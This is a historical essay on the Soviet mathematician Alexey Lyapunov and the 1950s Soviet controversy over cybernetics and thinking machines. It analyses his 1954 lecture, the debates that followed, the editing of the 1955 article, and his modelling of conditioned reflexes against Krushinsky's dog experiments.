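# Alexey Lyapunov on whether machines can think

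## The Soviet dispute over thinking machines and Lyapunov's part in it

Alexey Andreevich Lyapunov (1911–1973) was a Soviet mathematician who led the campaign to win acceptance for cybernetics in the USSR. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living organisms. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked it, largely for the idea that a computer resembles a brain and might think. Its defenders therefore had to address whether machines can think. In a lecture in June 1954, Lyapunov argued that they cannot, because a computer only carries out what a person has already thought through. He returned to machines, brains and living things in papers through the 1960s, several of them co-written.

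Lyapunov came to the subject from pure mathematics. According to the centenary volume edited by Lyapunova, Fedotov and Fet (2011), *Алексей Андреевич Ляпунов*, he never finished university. He refused to sign a letter calling for the demolition of churches, fell out with his classmates and stopped attending, and Moscow University expelled him at the end of 1929. Nikolai Luzin, who headed the Moscow school of set theory, trained him instead. Lyapunov fought in the war as an artillery officer and from 1945 taught at the Dzerzhinsky Artillery Academy in Moscow. In 1953 he joined a new Division of Applied Mathematics at the invitation of the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh and set up a cybernetics department there. From 1954 to 1964 he ran a cybernetics seminar at Moscow University that attracted biologists, linguists, economists, philosophers and army officers. He founded the series *Problems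 of Cybernetics*, whose first issue came out in 1958, and moved to Novosibirsk in early 1962 (the volume's biographical essay gives 1961).

### What cybernetics claimed about the brain

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Its central idea is feedback. A feedback device measures the result of each action and uses the measurement to correct the next. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed this way. Wiener proposed that one theory could cover the governor, the guided gun and an animal keeping its body temperature constant, since each takes in information and turns it into signals that direct something.

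Cyberneticians then extended the comparison to the brain. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, lists the parallels they drew between thinking and computation, between human memory and computer storage, and between the neuron, which either fires or does not, and the computer element, which is either on or off. One could accept that neurons and switches both have two states, and even that a brain and a computer can do some of the same jobs, without accepting that the computer thinks. Soviet critics tended to treat all three claims as one doctrine.

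The engineering half of cybernetics caused little trouble. Soviet engineers already had a well-developed theory of automatic regulation, and most of them took the new science calmly. Applying cybernetics to the brain caused more trouble because the official philosophy, dialectical materialism, had a view about it. Dialectical materialism holds that mind is a property of highly organised matter, and that higher forms of matter have their own laws, which can't be reduced to those of lower forms. The claim that thinking is computation seems to deny the second part, an error known as mechanicism. Wiener had also written that information is neither matter nor energy, which sounded like the opposite error, idealism. Gerovitch notes in a later popular article for Nautilus that critics accused cybernetics of both errors at once.

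### The press campaign

The attacks began in May 1950, when Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, published an article mocking the American craze for "thinking machines". He was responding to the January cover of *Time*, which showed a Harvard computer with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?", and had apparently not read Wiener. Peters (2012) reports in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that Soviet research libraries then removed Wiener's book from regular circulation, leaving copies only in secret military collections. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky followed with two pieces accusing Wiener of reducing human thought to formal operations with signs. A series of similar titles appeared from 1952.

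The fullest statement of the case came in 1953, when the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" under the pseudonym "Materialist". Most of the article is political abuse, but it also contains an argument against thinking machines.

Materialist starts from a claim by the London professor John Young, who had called the brain a giant computer with 15 billion cells, while the largest machine yet built had 23,000 valves. On that view, brain and machine differ only in quantity. Materialist replies that they differ in kind, first because people designed the machine's self-regulation down to the last screw, so it can act only on their instructions. This is the article's most durable point, and it does not depend on Marxism. Lyapunov, on the other side of the dispute, relied on a version of it a year later. But knowing that a machine's abilities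 came from the people who built it does not obviously tell us what those abilities are.

The second reason comes from Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist whose work on conditioned reflexes had become official doctrine. A conditioned reflex is a response that an animal acquires when a signal, such as a bell, repeatedly accompanies a stimulus that already produces the response. Pavlov added that humans also have speech, a "second signal system" that lets them abstract and generalise. Wiener had said that nothing prevents a computer from showing conditioned reflexes, and the British researcher Grey Walter had built a small machine that started moving at a whistle, approached a weak light, backed away from a strong one and steered around obstacles. Materialist dismisses the machine as a mechanism driven by signals, with nothing in common with human reflexes. But the same article describes the brain's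 activity as reflex activity, strictly determined by outside influences. Materialist therefore needs a further reason to deny that a determined response in motors and valves is a reflex, and offers only the complexity of the cortex and the special role of speech.

Materialist also argues from consciousness, saying that the cyberneticians, like the American behaviourists before them, left consciousness out of their account because they could not ascribe it to a machine. The article cites the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who held that since we cannot attribute a consciousness like ours to these machines, we should not identify what they do with thinking. This is a serious position, but the article supports it only by appealing to a famous name and does not defend the premise that machines cannot be conscious.

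The politics takes up far more room. Wiener had warned that automation would devalue the ordinary human brain as the first industrial revolution had devalued the arm. He meant this as a criticism of capitalism, but Materialist read it as a plan for factories with no workers and therefore no strikes.

The 1954 edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, printed in one and a half million copies, summed all this up in a single entry. It called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudo-science" and a modern form of mechanicism. According to the entry, older mechanists compared living things to simple mechanisms, whereas cyberneticians compare them to electronic machines and so equate the work of the brain with that of a calculating machine. This is the dialectical materialist objection again, that anyone who makes the comparison ignores the distinct laws of higher forms of matter. If this is right,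 it rules out thinking machines however good they get, and no experiment with a machine could count against it.

These critics objected to likening computers to people, not to computers themselves. Materialist praises computers warmly for their speed and for never making mistakes, and says that Soviet builders and planners need them. As Gerovitch puts it, the critics saw cybernetics as a pseudo-science but did not see computers as "pseudo-machines".

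### Words that implied too much

The military urgently wanted computers, but most of the literature useful to Soviet computer specialists was American and described the machines in terms of brains and memories. The specialists' solution was what Gerovitch calls "de-ideologization". They separated the neutral technical content of a Western theory from its philosophical claims, then kept the technical content and let critics attack the philosophy.

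Soviet scientists often changed their vocabulary to avoid suggesting that machines think. In 1951 a colleague advised Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet stored-program computer, to avoid the term "logical operations". Logical reasoning was considered part of philosophy, and the phrase might suggest that the machine reasons. "Memory" usually became "storage", "information" became "data", and a "servomechanism" became a "tracking device". One Soviet scientist said that replacing "memory" with "storage" would block Wiener's analogies, but that the words "would still have the same meaning".

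Editors did the same to translations. The preface to the 1952 Russian version of the American handbook *High-Speed Computing Devices* said that the editor had removed the book's dubious analogies between people and machines. Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, came out in Russian as "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission".

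Some of the Soviet scientists who dismissed the idea of thinking machines may have meant it. In a secret 1952 report on the state of Soviet computing, Lebedev and Keldysh mentioned the Western comparison between computer and brain only to say that "such claims are totally absurd". The public would not see the report, but officials would, so it does not prove that the two men were sincere. Keldysh hired Lyapunov the following year, and Lyapunov's own denial that machines think is just as hard to interpret, because it was the safe thing to say and he may well have believed it.

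This caution led specialists to play down uses such as modelling a nervous system or an economy, which looked suspect if a computer was officially a giant calculator. That makes the title Lyapunov chose in 1954, "On the Use of Mathematical Machines for Logical Purposes", somewhat significant. "Mathematical machine" was the usual, uncontroversial Soviet term for a computer, but Lebedev's colleague had warned against the word "logical" three years earlier.

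### How bad was it?

The philosopher of science Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, thinks the popular story that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics, or that the authorities banned it, is badly overstated. He points out that Materialist's article had no visible consequences. Stalin died in March 1953, his successors were fighting over power, and a party apparatus trained to wait for orders had nobody to tell it to start a national campaign against cybernetics. Krushanov suspects the article appeared because *Voprosy filosofii* had a new chief editor who needed to make a mark.

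In a 2016 book, Vasily Pikhorovich repeats a rumour that the dictionary entry was written not by a philosopher but by Lebedev's own deputy, who then offered it to Lebedev to sign. Pikhorovich had the story from an anonymous source and does not vouch for it. Lebedev's secret report shows that he had no patience for talk of electronic brains, so the rumour is not absurd, but very little should be concluded from it.

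The dates are a bigger problem for the argument about Stalin's death. Peters traces the attacks back to 1950, when Stalin was still alive to give orders, and the removal of Wiener's book from the libraries followed Agapov's article of that year. Krushanov deals only with the publications of 1953 and 1954. But Peters agrees that the campaign was mild by the standards of the time, and geneticists fared far worse. He finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and he quotes the Soviet writer Ilia Novik, who said that cybernetics had emerged as "a normal pseudo-science", one which its critics berated with a certain fatigue. Two of the early attackers were a journalist and a psychologist, which gives some support to Krushanov's defence of the philosophers.

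Soviet computing had lavish military funding throughout, so the word "ban" is wrong for it. The word is closer to the truth for the opinion that computers did anything like thinking. Until about 1955, a Soviet scientist could build a computer and say in print that it calculated faster than any human, but could not comfortably express that opinion in print.

### Lyapunov enters the dispute

In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer and former student of Lyapunov's, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a computer design bureau and decided that it was serious science. He told Lyapunov, who urged him to write an article and offered to co-author it. They later brought in Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician high up in the atomic weapons programme, whose name protected it. According to Peters, the editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to print the article if the Party consented. The Party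 officials were sympathetic, but wanted some public lectures first to prepare people for it.

Lyapunov and Kitov spent 1953 and 1954 giving lectures. When Lyapunov spoke at the Energy Institute in Moscow in June 1954, he had tacit approval but still had to win over his audience. His university seminar moved faster. Its first recorded session, in October 1954, dealt with a program for forming conditioned reflexes, which Materialist had ruled out a year before. The joint article appeared in 1955, in the journal that had published Materialist.

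The table below lists Lyapunov's main texts and talks on machines, brains and the nature of life, drawn mostly from the bibliography and seminar records in Lyapunova and colleagues. The earliest item, from before the wider Soviet debate, is his clearest answer to whether machines can think. Its transcript was first published in 1998, so few people outside the room can have known of it before then.

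| Date | Text or talk | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1954 | "On the Use of Mathematical Machines for Logical Purposes" (lecture) | Lyapunov |
| 1955 | "The Main Features of Cybernetics" | Sobolev, Kitov, Lyapunov |
| 14 November 1955 | "An Algorithmic Scheme of an Elementary Mechanism of Thinking" (seminar talk) | Lyapunov |
| 1957, again in 1958 | "Cybernetics and Natural Science" | Lyapunov, Sobolev |
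| 1958 | "On Some General Questions of Cybernetics" | Lyapunov |
| 1961 | "Electronic Calculating Machines and the Nervous System" | Lyapunov |
| 1961, again in 1963 | "Theoretical Problems of Cybernetics" | Lyapunov, Yablonsky |
| 1962, again in 1963 | "On Control Systems of Living Nature and the General Understanding of Life Processes" | Lyapunov |

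## Lyapunov's 1954 argument that computers do not think

Lyapunov's lecture at the Energy Institute on 24 June 1954 has a section titled "Can machines think", and his answer is no. He first grants that a computer does more than arithmetic, since it also determines which numbers to take, where to put the results and in what order to perform the operations. Given a program for a whole class of related problems, it can do complicated and sensible work without further help, and in one day it can finish what would take several dozen people several months. Lyapunov admits that this creates the impression that the machine thinks, or even thinks better than people do. He says the impression is false because it treats work that a person makes the machine do as the machine's own conscious act.

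His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer does something useful only because a person has written a program for it.
2. To write the program, the person must already have thought about the problem and, in principle, solved it.
3. So the computer only carries out a person's plan.
4. A lathe also only carries out a person's plan, and nobody believes that a lathe thinks.
5. So a computer does not think either, and its invention raises no new question for the theory of knowledge.

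The lathe comparison shows that a machine can save a lot of skilled labour without thinking. Making nuts and bolts by hand would also take a great many people, yet no one says that the lathe replaces the human brain. This removes one reason for believing that machines think, but it doesn't show that computers don't. For that, Lyapunov needs the claim that a person has solved the problem "in principle" beforehand. That phrase is ambiguous, because someone can have a method that is sure to produce the answer without having any idea what the answer is.

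### The lifts of Moscow University

Lyapunov's main example shows this. Suppose engineers are designing the lift controls for a large building such as Moscow University, and they need to know whether any combination of button presses could cause an accident.

They give each button one digit in the computer's memory, which is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 if not, so each string of ones and zeros stands for one combination of presses. They write a program that works out which electrical circuits are closed for any string. They then have the machine run through every possible string and check that the lift always takes the right path and that no dangerous circuit ever closes.

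With *n* buttons there are 2ⁿ combinations. Lyapunov gives no count for the lifts, but elsewhere in the lecture he says that three buttons can select any one of eight devices and ten can select any one of a thousand, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A patient engineer could check 1,024 combinations by hand, but twenty buttons give 1,048,576. A speaker at the later discussion of the lecture mentioned the IBM 701, an American machine that did 250,000 operations a minute. If each check took only one operation (it would take many), that machine would need about four minutes for twenty buttons and more than eight years for forty.

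People decided what counts as an accident, chose the code and worked out how to get from pressed buttons to closed circuits. The machine only goes through the list, but by the end it may have found a dangerous combination that had never occurred to anyone. The engineers had solved the problem in the sense that they had a reliable method, but they did not know the answer, or they wouldn't have needed the machine. By contrast, someone who sets up a lathe to cut a nut already knows what the nut will look like.

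If the engineers gave the 1,024 combinations to a clerk with exact instructions, the clerk would only be carrying out someone else's plan, yet the clerk can certainly think. So carrying out another person's plan doesn't show that something doesn't think. Lyapunov could reply that checking a long list isn't thinking, whoever does it. That seems right, or at least it isn't very impressive thinking, but it is a new argument, about the kind of work rather than who planned it.

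### Deciding theorems from axioms

Although Lyapunov denied that machines think, he believed they could do a great deal, including translating between languages, playing draughts and chess, and dispatching. He also argued that the points, lines and equations of Euclid's geometry could be encoded as ones and zeros. A program could then, he said, take any statement, such as Pythagoras' theorem, and determine whether it follows from Euclid's axioms, contradicts them or is independent of them. He saw only technical difficulties in the way, and thought the same was possible for every field of science with clearly stated axioms.

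Lyapunov was right about elementary geometry but wrong about axiomatised science in general. In work published in 1948, the logician Alfred Tarski gave a procedure that decides every statement in a restricted version of elementary geometry, which refers to points but not to arbitrary sets of points.

A machine could list all possible proofs from the axioms, one after another. If a statement follows from the axioms or contradicts them, a proof or disproof eventually turns up. If the statement is independent, the machine goes on forever and can never report that nothing will turn up. This never happens in Tarski's geometry, because the axioms settle every statement, but it does happen in arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, provided some rule can list them, leaves some statements undecided. Lyapunov's program is impossible because, as Alonzo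 Church and Alan Turing separately proved in 1936, no program can tell for every set of axioms and every statement whether the statement follows. Gödel's theorem alone doesn't rule the program out, since it is supposed to report independence as one of its three results.

Lyapunov certainly knew about such limits by 1957, when he and the mathematician Sergei Yablonsky wrote an article, which Lyapunova and colleagues reprint, about a theorem of his old friend and teacher Pyotr Novikov. The theorem concerns groups, which are collections of elements that one can multiply together and whose multiplication one can undo. Mathematicians often describe a group by giving a few letters and a few equations between strings of letters, or "words". One may replace any part of a word with a string that the equations make equal to it. The word problem is to find an algorithm that tells whether any two given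 words are equal. An algorithm here is an exact list of rules that solves every problem of a given class step by step. If there are two letters and the only equation is *ab* = *ba*, one can just count the letters, with an inverse counting as minus one. Novikov proved that for some groups no such algorithm exists.

The article explains why this was new. Mathematicians already knew that no one can trisect every angle with ruler and compass, but that result applies only to those tools. Church, Emil Post and Turing had defined "algorithm" in general and found the first problems that no algorithm can solve. Those problems were artificial, however, whereas mathematicians had been working on the word problem for more than forty years. Its unsolvability is also a direct counterexample to what Lyapunov said in 1954. The equations that define a group are about as clear as axioms can be, and two words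 are equal exactly when their equality follows from those equations and the general axioms for groups.

It is unclear whether Lyapunov knew this in June 1954. An article he wrote in 1952 for Novikov's fiftieth birthday discusses questions that set theory apparently cannot settle, so he knew about independence, and his imagined program allows for it. The lecture also lists the theory of algorithms among the new fields that computers had made important. He may have been simplifying for an audience of power engineers, or he may not have connected the two subjects.

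The limits on what exact rules can solve don't support Lyapunov's case, because they also apply to a person who follows such rules with a pencil. To argue from them that computers don't think, he would have to show that people can solve problems that no rules can solve, and he never tries to.

Lyapunov argues that the creative work comes before the machine starts. Formalising a science means writing it as explicit axioms and rules that a machine can apply. To do that, he says, people must master its concepts, pick out its principles, find the connections between them, state its questions clearly and learn to answer them. Most of this is plausible, but learning to answer the questions is not part of formalising a science. The usual axioms for whole numbers fit on one page, and people who accepted them all have spent centuries failing to answer simple questions about primes. If people had to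 answer all the questions before they could write down the axioms, Lyapunov's theorem machine would have nothing left to do.

### What the denial did for cybernetics

Lyapunov barely argues against the foreign authors who equated computers with brains. He calls their mistake too obvious to need special examination and asks instead why anyone makes it. He suggests that the country's enemies deliberately attach bad philosophy to promising new sciences so that Soviet scientists will distrust those sciences. In his view, the 1953 critic of cybernetics judged the philosophy correctly but nearly fell for this tactic by failing to notice the valuable science behind it.

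Denying that machines think was politically useful to Lyapunov. It let him agree with the critics on that point and still accuse them of helping the enemy by rejecting cybernetics. But his argument about programs and lathes doesn't depend on the politics.

Lyapunov also thought that part of the comparison between computers and the brain was scientific. He said that nerve fibres, like switches, have only two states, so a mathematical theory of control systems built from such simple elements might help in studying the nervous system. He refused to extend this to human society, because people are not elements that answer only yes or no.

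### The discussion in November

The institute met again on 29 November 1954 to discuss the lecture, once its members had had time to read the transcript. Lyapunov opened by reporting that a group of young mathematicians at the Academy of Sciences had built a "programming program", with which a machine could expand a person's short description of a program into a finished one. Programs that used to take a month to prepare now took three days of preparation and five minutes of machine time.

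Lyapunov presented this as progress in using machines as aids to thinking, but it made his June argument harder to state. In June he had argued that a person did the thinking because a person wrote the program. Now a machine was writing much of the program. Lyapunov could still say, correctly, that people had written the programming program, but they were now one step further from the solution.

Mikhail Kartsev, a computer designer at the institute, attacked the lathe comparison. He said that an excavator replaces 12,000 diggers, yet people call it clever only in the sense that clever people made it. Some of them talk differently about computers because the work is different. A lathe operator turns a metal rod into a nut, while a human calculator starts with numbers, works on them in the head and ends with another number, dealing with abstractions throughout. The machine handles only physical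 representations of numbers, but this is no objection, since the brain presumably does the same.

This seems to be a good objection to the claim that computers raise no new questions about knowledge. But Kartsev concluded only that a lot of what people call mental work is really mechanical, not that computers think. He thought a machine could take over any work that uses a finite number of concepts under definite laws, however complicated. He expected machines to translate very well one day but never to write a novel, and his only stated reason for the second prediction was that creative work needs imagination.

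Eduard Meerovich, a theorist of electrodynamics, asked what Lyapunov meant by a "creative act". If multiplying 27 by 7 is a creative act, then the machine can perform one. Meerovich was not defending thinking machines (he was one of those who preferred the word "storage" to "memory"), but his complaint was fair. If "creative" just means whatever machines can't do, then it is trivially true that machines do nothing creative.

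Nikolai Lenov, an engineer who designed analogue computers, used chess to argue that a machine could never, even in principle, replace the human brain. He reasoned that chess should suit a machine perfectly, because the rules are exact and the pieces few. Yet a simple program that examined every line of play three moves ahead and compared the total value of each side's pieces needed 16 minutes a move and played terribly. Searching every line to the end of the game would take an astronomical time. A better program would need better criteria for judging positions, and Lenov thought these would come only with a complete theory of chess.

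Kartsev answered that Lenov was confusing what is possible in principle with what existing machines could do. Lyapunov seems to have agreed, at least about chess. When another speaker asked whether a perfect chess-playing machine would need a finite number of program elements, Lyapunov called out that the number was finite but in the millions. Lenov was right that blind search wasn't enough, but wrong that doing better would take a complete theory of chess. Chess programs now beat every human player, though nobody has such a theory.

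Pyotr Zubkov, who worked with analogue machines, proposed treating the question of whether machines can think as the question of whether, and how far, they can model the processes of higher nervous activity. No model copies everything. A chain of separate electrical components can model a power line for some purposes, but it lacks the features of a wave travelling along the line. Only experiment shows where a model is accurate. Zubkov expected any model of the mind to be partial and poor, though perhaps useful. His question is much easier to investigate than the original one, but someone could answer it completely and still not know whether the machine thinks.

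Viktor Taft, a specialist in electrical circuits, objected to comparing machines with organisms at all. He accepted the technical work but thought Wiener went wrong when he applied the laws of automatic machines to living things and society. He pointed out that inventors of the sewing machine failed for a long time because they tried to copy the movements of the human hand. This example does little to support his objection. The modern sewing machine sews although it works nothing like a hand, so a machine might also think without working like a brain.

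Nikolai Ovchinnikov, from the Institute of Philosophy, replied that science begins where generalisation begins. Newton found one law for a falling stone and the planets. Taft interrupted to say that he had meant unfounded generalisations, which is reasonable, but then he needed to show that this one was unfounded. Ovchinnikov himself objected to the idea of thinking machines. He thought the best argument against it was the social nature of thought, rather than creativity. In his view, thought arises only in people who live in a society, under conditions that no machine can reproduce.

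Only one speaker said outright that machines could think. The minutes list him only as Murzin, with a note suggesting that he was a lieutenant colonel. He agreed that a machine with a program fixed in advance would never think. But he argued that a sufficiently complex device with sense organs and the ability to develop would, like a newborn child, not work properly at first and then form its own reflexes. This argument challenges Lyapunov's premise, because nobody would have planned in advance what such a machine ended up doing. Ovchinnikov replied by citing Engels's view that even an exact reproduction of the brain's processes would not exhaust the essence of thought. The chairman then closed the debate.

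### Lyapunov's reply

Lyapunov did not respond to Murzin in his closing speech, but he gave way on two other points. He said that he had expressed himself badly about the lathe and had meant only that computers do not affect the basic choice between materialism and idealism. He also now accepted that computers raise special questions, which philosophy would have to absorb. This was more than a correction of wording, because in June he had said three times, in slightly different ways, that a computer was no different from any other machine.

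He also tried to define a creative act as one in which a person introduces something entirely new. A machine, he argued, can do only what a person foresaw and put into it, and cannot produce anything of an absolutely different quality. His example was the Michelson experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and helped clear the way for relativity. Lyapunov could imagine a machine comparing the result with classical optics and mechanics and concluding that it did not fit, but he could not imagine it going on to create something fundamentally new.

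This position is better and more modest than the one Lyapunov took in June. He no longer needs a person to have already solved each problem, only to have supplied the framework in which the machine works. But noticing that an experiment contradicts the physics of the day is already quite an achievement, and his only argument that a machine couldn't take the next step is that he can't picture it doing so.

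Machines have since proved theorems that no person had proved. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes two different cases: Levent Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis, for which he spent months giving the AI model Claude expert guidance, and 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. Lyapunov's June premise could still fit the first case, because Alpöge guided the model. But a person who only types in a question has not solved the problem first, even in principle, so the premise is false as Lyapunov stated it. His defenders would have to rely on his November claim about creating something fundamentally new.

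## What Lyapunov wrote about modelling thought after 1954

In June 1954 Lyapunov told the power engineers that a computer was no different from any other machine. In August 1955 Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in the journal that had printed Materialist's attack. They described the theory of computers as a theory of "self-organising logical processes, similar to the processes of human thinking". After several pages on how alike machines and brains are, they still denied that a machine could equal a brain.

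Lyapunov probably didn't write the first draft of the article, so its contrast with the lecture may not mean that he changed his mind within a year. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, introduces a translation of the article together with a short biography of Kitov by Yury Revich. According to Revich, Kitov wrote the article long before it appeared, Lyapunov helped to finish it, and Sobolev joined to give it authority. The biography isn't neutral, since it calls Kitov the father of Soviet cybernetics. Still, if Kitov's draft is older than June 1954, the contrast between the lecture and the article is partly a contrast between two people. The final text is more recent, since according to a footnote it takes account of discussions of the authors' lectures, including those at the Energy Institute. Lyapunov also signed the article and defended it in front of the editors, so he presumably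 accepted most of it.

### Computers and nerve cells in the 1955 article

The article treats thinking as a form of control. Every regulator has a law by which it turns information into control signals. These laws range from that of a simple mechanical device, where the signal is proportional to the error, to "the most complex laws of human thinking".

By their measure of information, each message from a source with *n* equally likely messages carries log₂ *n* units. Ten lift buttons, with 1,024 equally likely combinations, therefore carry ten units. If the messages have different probabilities *p*₁, ..., *p*ₙ, the average is *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ. The formula doesn't depend on what the signal is made of or what it means, so it applies equally well to a nerve and a telephone wire but can't show that either understands anything.

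The authors use "self-organising" in a quite modest sense. A computer can choose its next step according to the results so far. It also stores its program as numbers in the same memory as its data, so it can do arithmetic on its own instructions and change them. A person supplies the starting program and some general principles, and the machine works out its further program from there. This describes a computer much better than the comparison with a lathe did, since a lathe does not change its own instructions while it works.

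The authors also compare the parts of computers and brains. Everything a computer does is a long chain of choices between two values. A neuron fires if enough of the neurons connected to it have fired within a very short time, unless it is still recovering from its last discharge or an inhibitory connection blocks it. They admit that this picture is very simplified. They make a small logical mistake in thinking that multiplication and "logical addition", in which 1 + 1 = 1, are enough to build any function of ones and zeros. These operations are "and" and "or", which can't produce a 1 from zeros alone, so they can't express "not".

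Materialist had denied that machines could have conditioned reflexes or anything like speech. Lyapunov and his coauthors reply that a program can respond to a signal more reliably the more often it occurs, and can lose the response if the signal is absent for long. They also say that a computer's commands and memory addresses are a "very primitive likeness" of language. The point about reflexes is much stronger than the one about language, because a command makes the machine do something but doesn't let it talk about anything.

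Then the authors turn to the differences. They call human thinking fundamentally and qualitatively different from the work of a computer, and say that machines will never replace the brain, just as excavators don't replace hands. They give several reasons:

- The brain has so many nerve cells, and so many possible connections between them, that it produces endlessly varied creative thought.
- Its small-scale wiring is partly random, while engineers exclude chance from a computer's circuits.
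- It keeps working when individual cells die, whereas one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can stop a computer.
- It never starts a task with an empty memory, as a computer can.
- It develops itself without limit, which no machine will ever do "in full measure".
- It can classify flexibly, search its memory for images, set up stable feedback, and analyse and combine concepts.

Most of these describe only the computers of 1955, and the authors say that engineers exclude chance "at present". Engineers could build in randomness or spare parts. The authors also list feedback among the brain's creative powers, which is odd because they had just explained how machines use it. Only the claim about self-development would support the word "never", and they offer no argument for that claim.

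### What the editors changed

The editors of *Voprosy filosofii* met on 26 May 1955 to discuss the page proofs. The transcript, printed in Pospelov and Fet's 1998 collection, shows how some of the wording came about. In the proofs, the difference between human thinking and a computer's work came down "in the final analysis" to the enormous difference in the number of elements. Mikhail Sidorov, the journal's executive secretary, read this out as a passage to correct. Ernest Kolman, a Marxist philosopher whose own article on cybernetics was also before the editors, said it was simply wrong.

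If the difference is only one of number, a large enough machine could close it. Materialist had attacked Young for much the same view two years earlier. Mark Rosenthal, the deputy chief editor, explained that by a qualitative difference philosophers meant instead the products of labour and of people's life in society. The printed article drops the disputed clause but still begins the next paragraph with the enormous number of nerve cells.

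Sidorov also disliked a statement that "at the present stage of their development" computers could model only separate, narrow processes of thought, because he worried readers would infer that later machines might replace people entirely. The printed version says only that computers can model such processes, with no mention of the present stage. An editor thus turned a statement about the machines of 1955 into one about machines in general, so the printed version may not reflect Lyapunov's considered view.

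Rosenthal also objected to the word "memory", saying that memory was a mental property and that the point was to keep some difference between human and machine. Kitov answered that they should see a difference where there was one. Lyapunov defended the word because all the students already used it, and it stayed in.

In Lyapunov's own opinion, everyone had a rough idea of what existing machines could do, but nobody could imagine what future ones would do. He thought it impossible to imagine a machine handling the whole of human consciousness. But for any single act of consciousness, such as a scientific discovery, he thought people could apparently always build a machine to perform it, provided they first gave it suitable capacities.

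Lyapunov's example was non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's axiom about parallel lines fails. He proposed giving the machine Euclid's axioms, letting it vary them, and watching which variants led to absurdity. He said the machine could then arrive at non-Euclidean geometry. Sidorov and Rosenthal both asked whether he meant after people had already discovered it.

For centuries mathematicians tried to prove the parallel axiom from the others. The hard part was to take its denial seriously as a geometry in its own right. A person who tells a machine to vary the axioms and keep whatever isn't absurd has already taken much of that step. Lyapunov replied that there might be too many variants for any person to examine. His reply shows how a machine might find some other geometry that nobody had thought of, but it doesn't answer the question about non-Euclidean geometry itself.

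He added that it would be careless to declare creative acts beyond a machine. If machines later managed them, he said, people would say that Soviet scientists had made wrong forecasts for ideological reasons. The printed article is more cautious, saying that computers reproduce only simple forms of thought with no element of creativity, and that human creativity is "practically" out of a machine's reach "in full measure". Those qualifications leave some room for the view Lyapunov had expressed at the meeting.

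The philosopher Pavel Kopnin wanted a firmer denial. He said that a machine can't set its own goals or decide how the content of a thought relates to reality. He also asked whether it could produce results that no person had reached, and Kitov said that it could. Kopnin objected that a machine works on a person's instructions, so the person must already have decided what result it can give. Lyapunov had used a very similar argument in June 1954, but Kitov, his co-author, now disagreed with it. Lyapunov didn't address Kopnin's point.

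### Reflexes and Krushinsky's dogs

The 1955 article recommends modelling as a way to study the brain. According to the article, physiologists had only been able to watch the brain at work, but now they could build crude models of thinking and experiment on those. Lyapunov tried this in a talk, "An Algorithmic Scheme of an Elementary Mechanism of Thinking", which he gave to his seminar on 14 November 1955. He named three levels of thinking: the unconditioned reflex, the conditioned reflex and what he called elementary extrapolation, which dogs have but hens do not.

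For the conditioned reflex, his method goes roughly like this:

1. Pick one act and leave the rest of the animal out of account.
2. List what goes in and what comes out. Here there is a stimulus *A* that always produces the response *B*, and a signal *C* that at first does not.
3. State the rule exactly. After *A* and *C* have occurred together many times, *C* alone produces *B*. If *C* then keeps coming without *A*, the response fades.
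4. Write the rule as a program and run it.
5. Compare the results with the animal's behaviour, as a whole and, if one likes, at selected points along the way.

Such a program doesn't always learn. Modest Haase-Rapoport, a member of the seminar, described a conditioned-reflex model on the Manchester computer. The model calculated a score from factors such as the reflex's current state and age, and with some settings chance played so large a part that no reflex formed. So a model can show something that a description in words would not.

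Lyapunov told the seminar that they could model anything they could describe clearly, but that a model always resembles the animal in function, not in process. If a program matches a dog's responses, its rule is enough to produce them. Because quite different rules can give the same responses, the match doesn't show that the dog's brain follows the same rule, let alone that the computer has whatever experience the dog has. Comparing program and dog at intermediate points would rule out some of the alternatives, but even a perfect match would leave open whether the machine thinks.

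Conditioned reflexes also complicate Lyapunov's earlier argument about programs. The programmer writes the rule for forming links, but the signals the machine later receives determine which links it forms. The programmer may therefore not know what the machine will later respond to. A person still designed the learning, but it is much less true that the person had already solved the problem.

Extrapolation was harder. In the biologist Leonid Krushinsky's experiments, an animal watches someone carry its food away in a box. Some animals run after the box and others don't. Lyapunov wondered whether this behaviour was just a set of conditioned reflexes. Suppose a dog has learned to respond to the signals *C*₁, ..., *C*ₙ. If it also responds to a new signal, *C*ₙ₊₁, that resembles them, it has extrapolated. Lyapunov compared this to working out a function's value at the next point from its values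 at *n* points.

Knowing a function's values at *n* points doesn't determine the next value, because some function fits every choice. By this comparison, the dog needs a standard of similarity, and a programmer who wants to model the dog has to specify it. Lyapunov recognised this problem and said it was completely unclear which signals belonged together. An animal has to generalise enough to see resemblances, but not so much that it can't tell things apart, and he didn't know where those limits lay.

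In one of several tests Krushinsky reported, a dog ate from a bowl behind a screen. Out of the dog's sight, a person then hid the bowl in a box. The person carried the box off to one side and a flat sheet of plywood, painted like the box, off to the other. A dog that went after the box behaved as if it understood that a bowl can't be inside a flat sheet.

| Test | Right | Wrong | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
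| Box against flat sheet | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| Wrapped box against empty hands | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Puppies of four to five months | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| Dogs new to an army unit | 35 | 29 | 30 |
| Dogs from the same unit, three months later | 17 | 1 | 2 |

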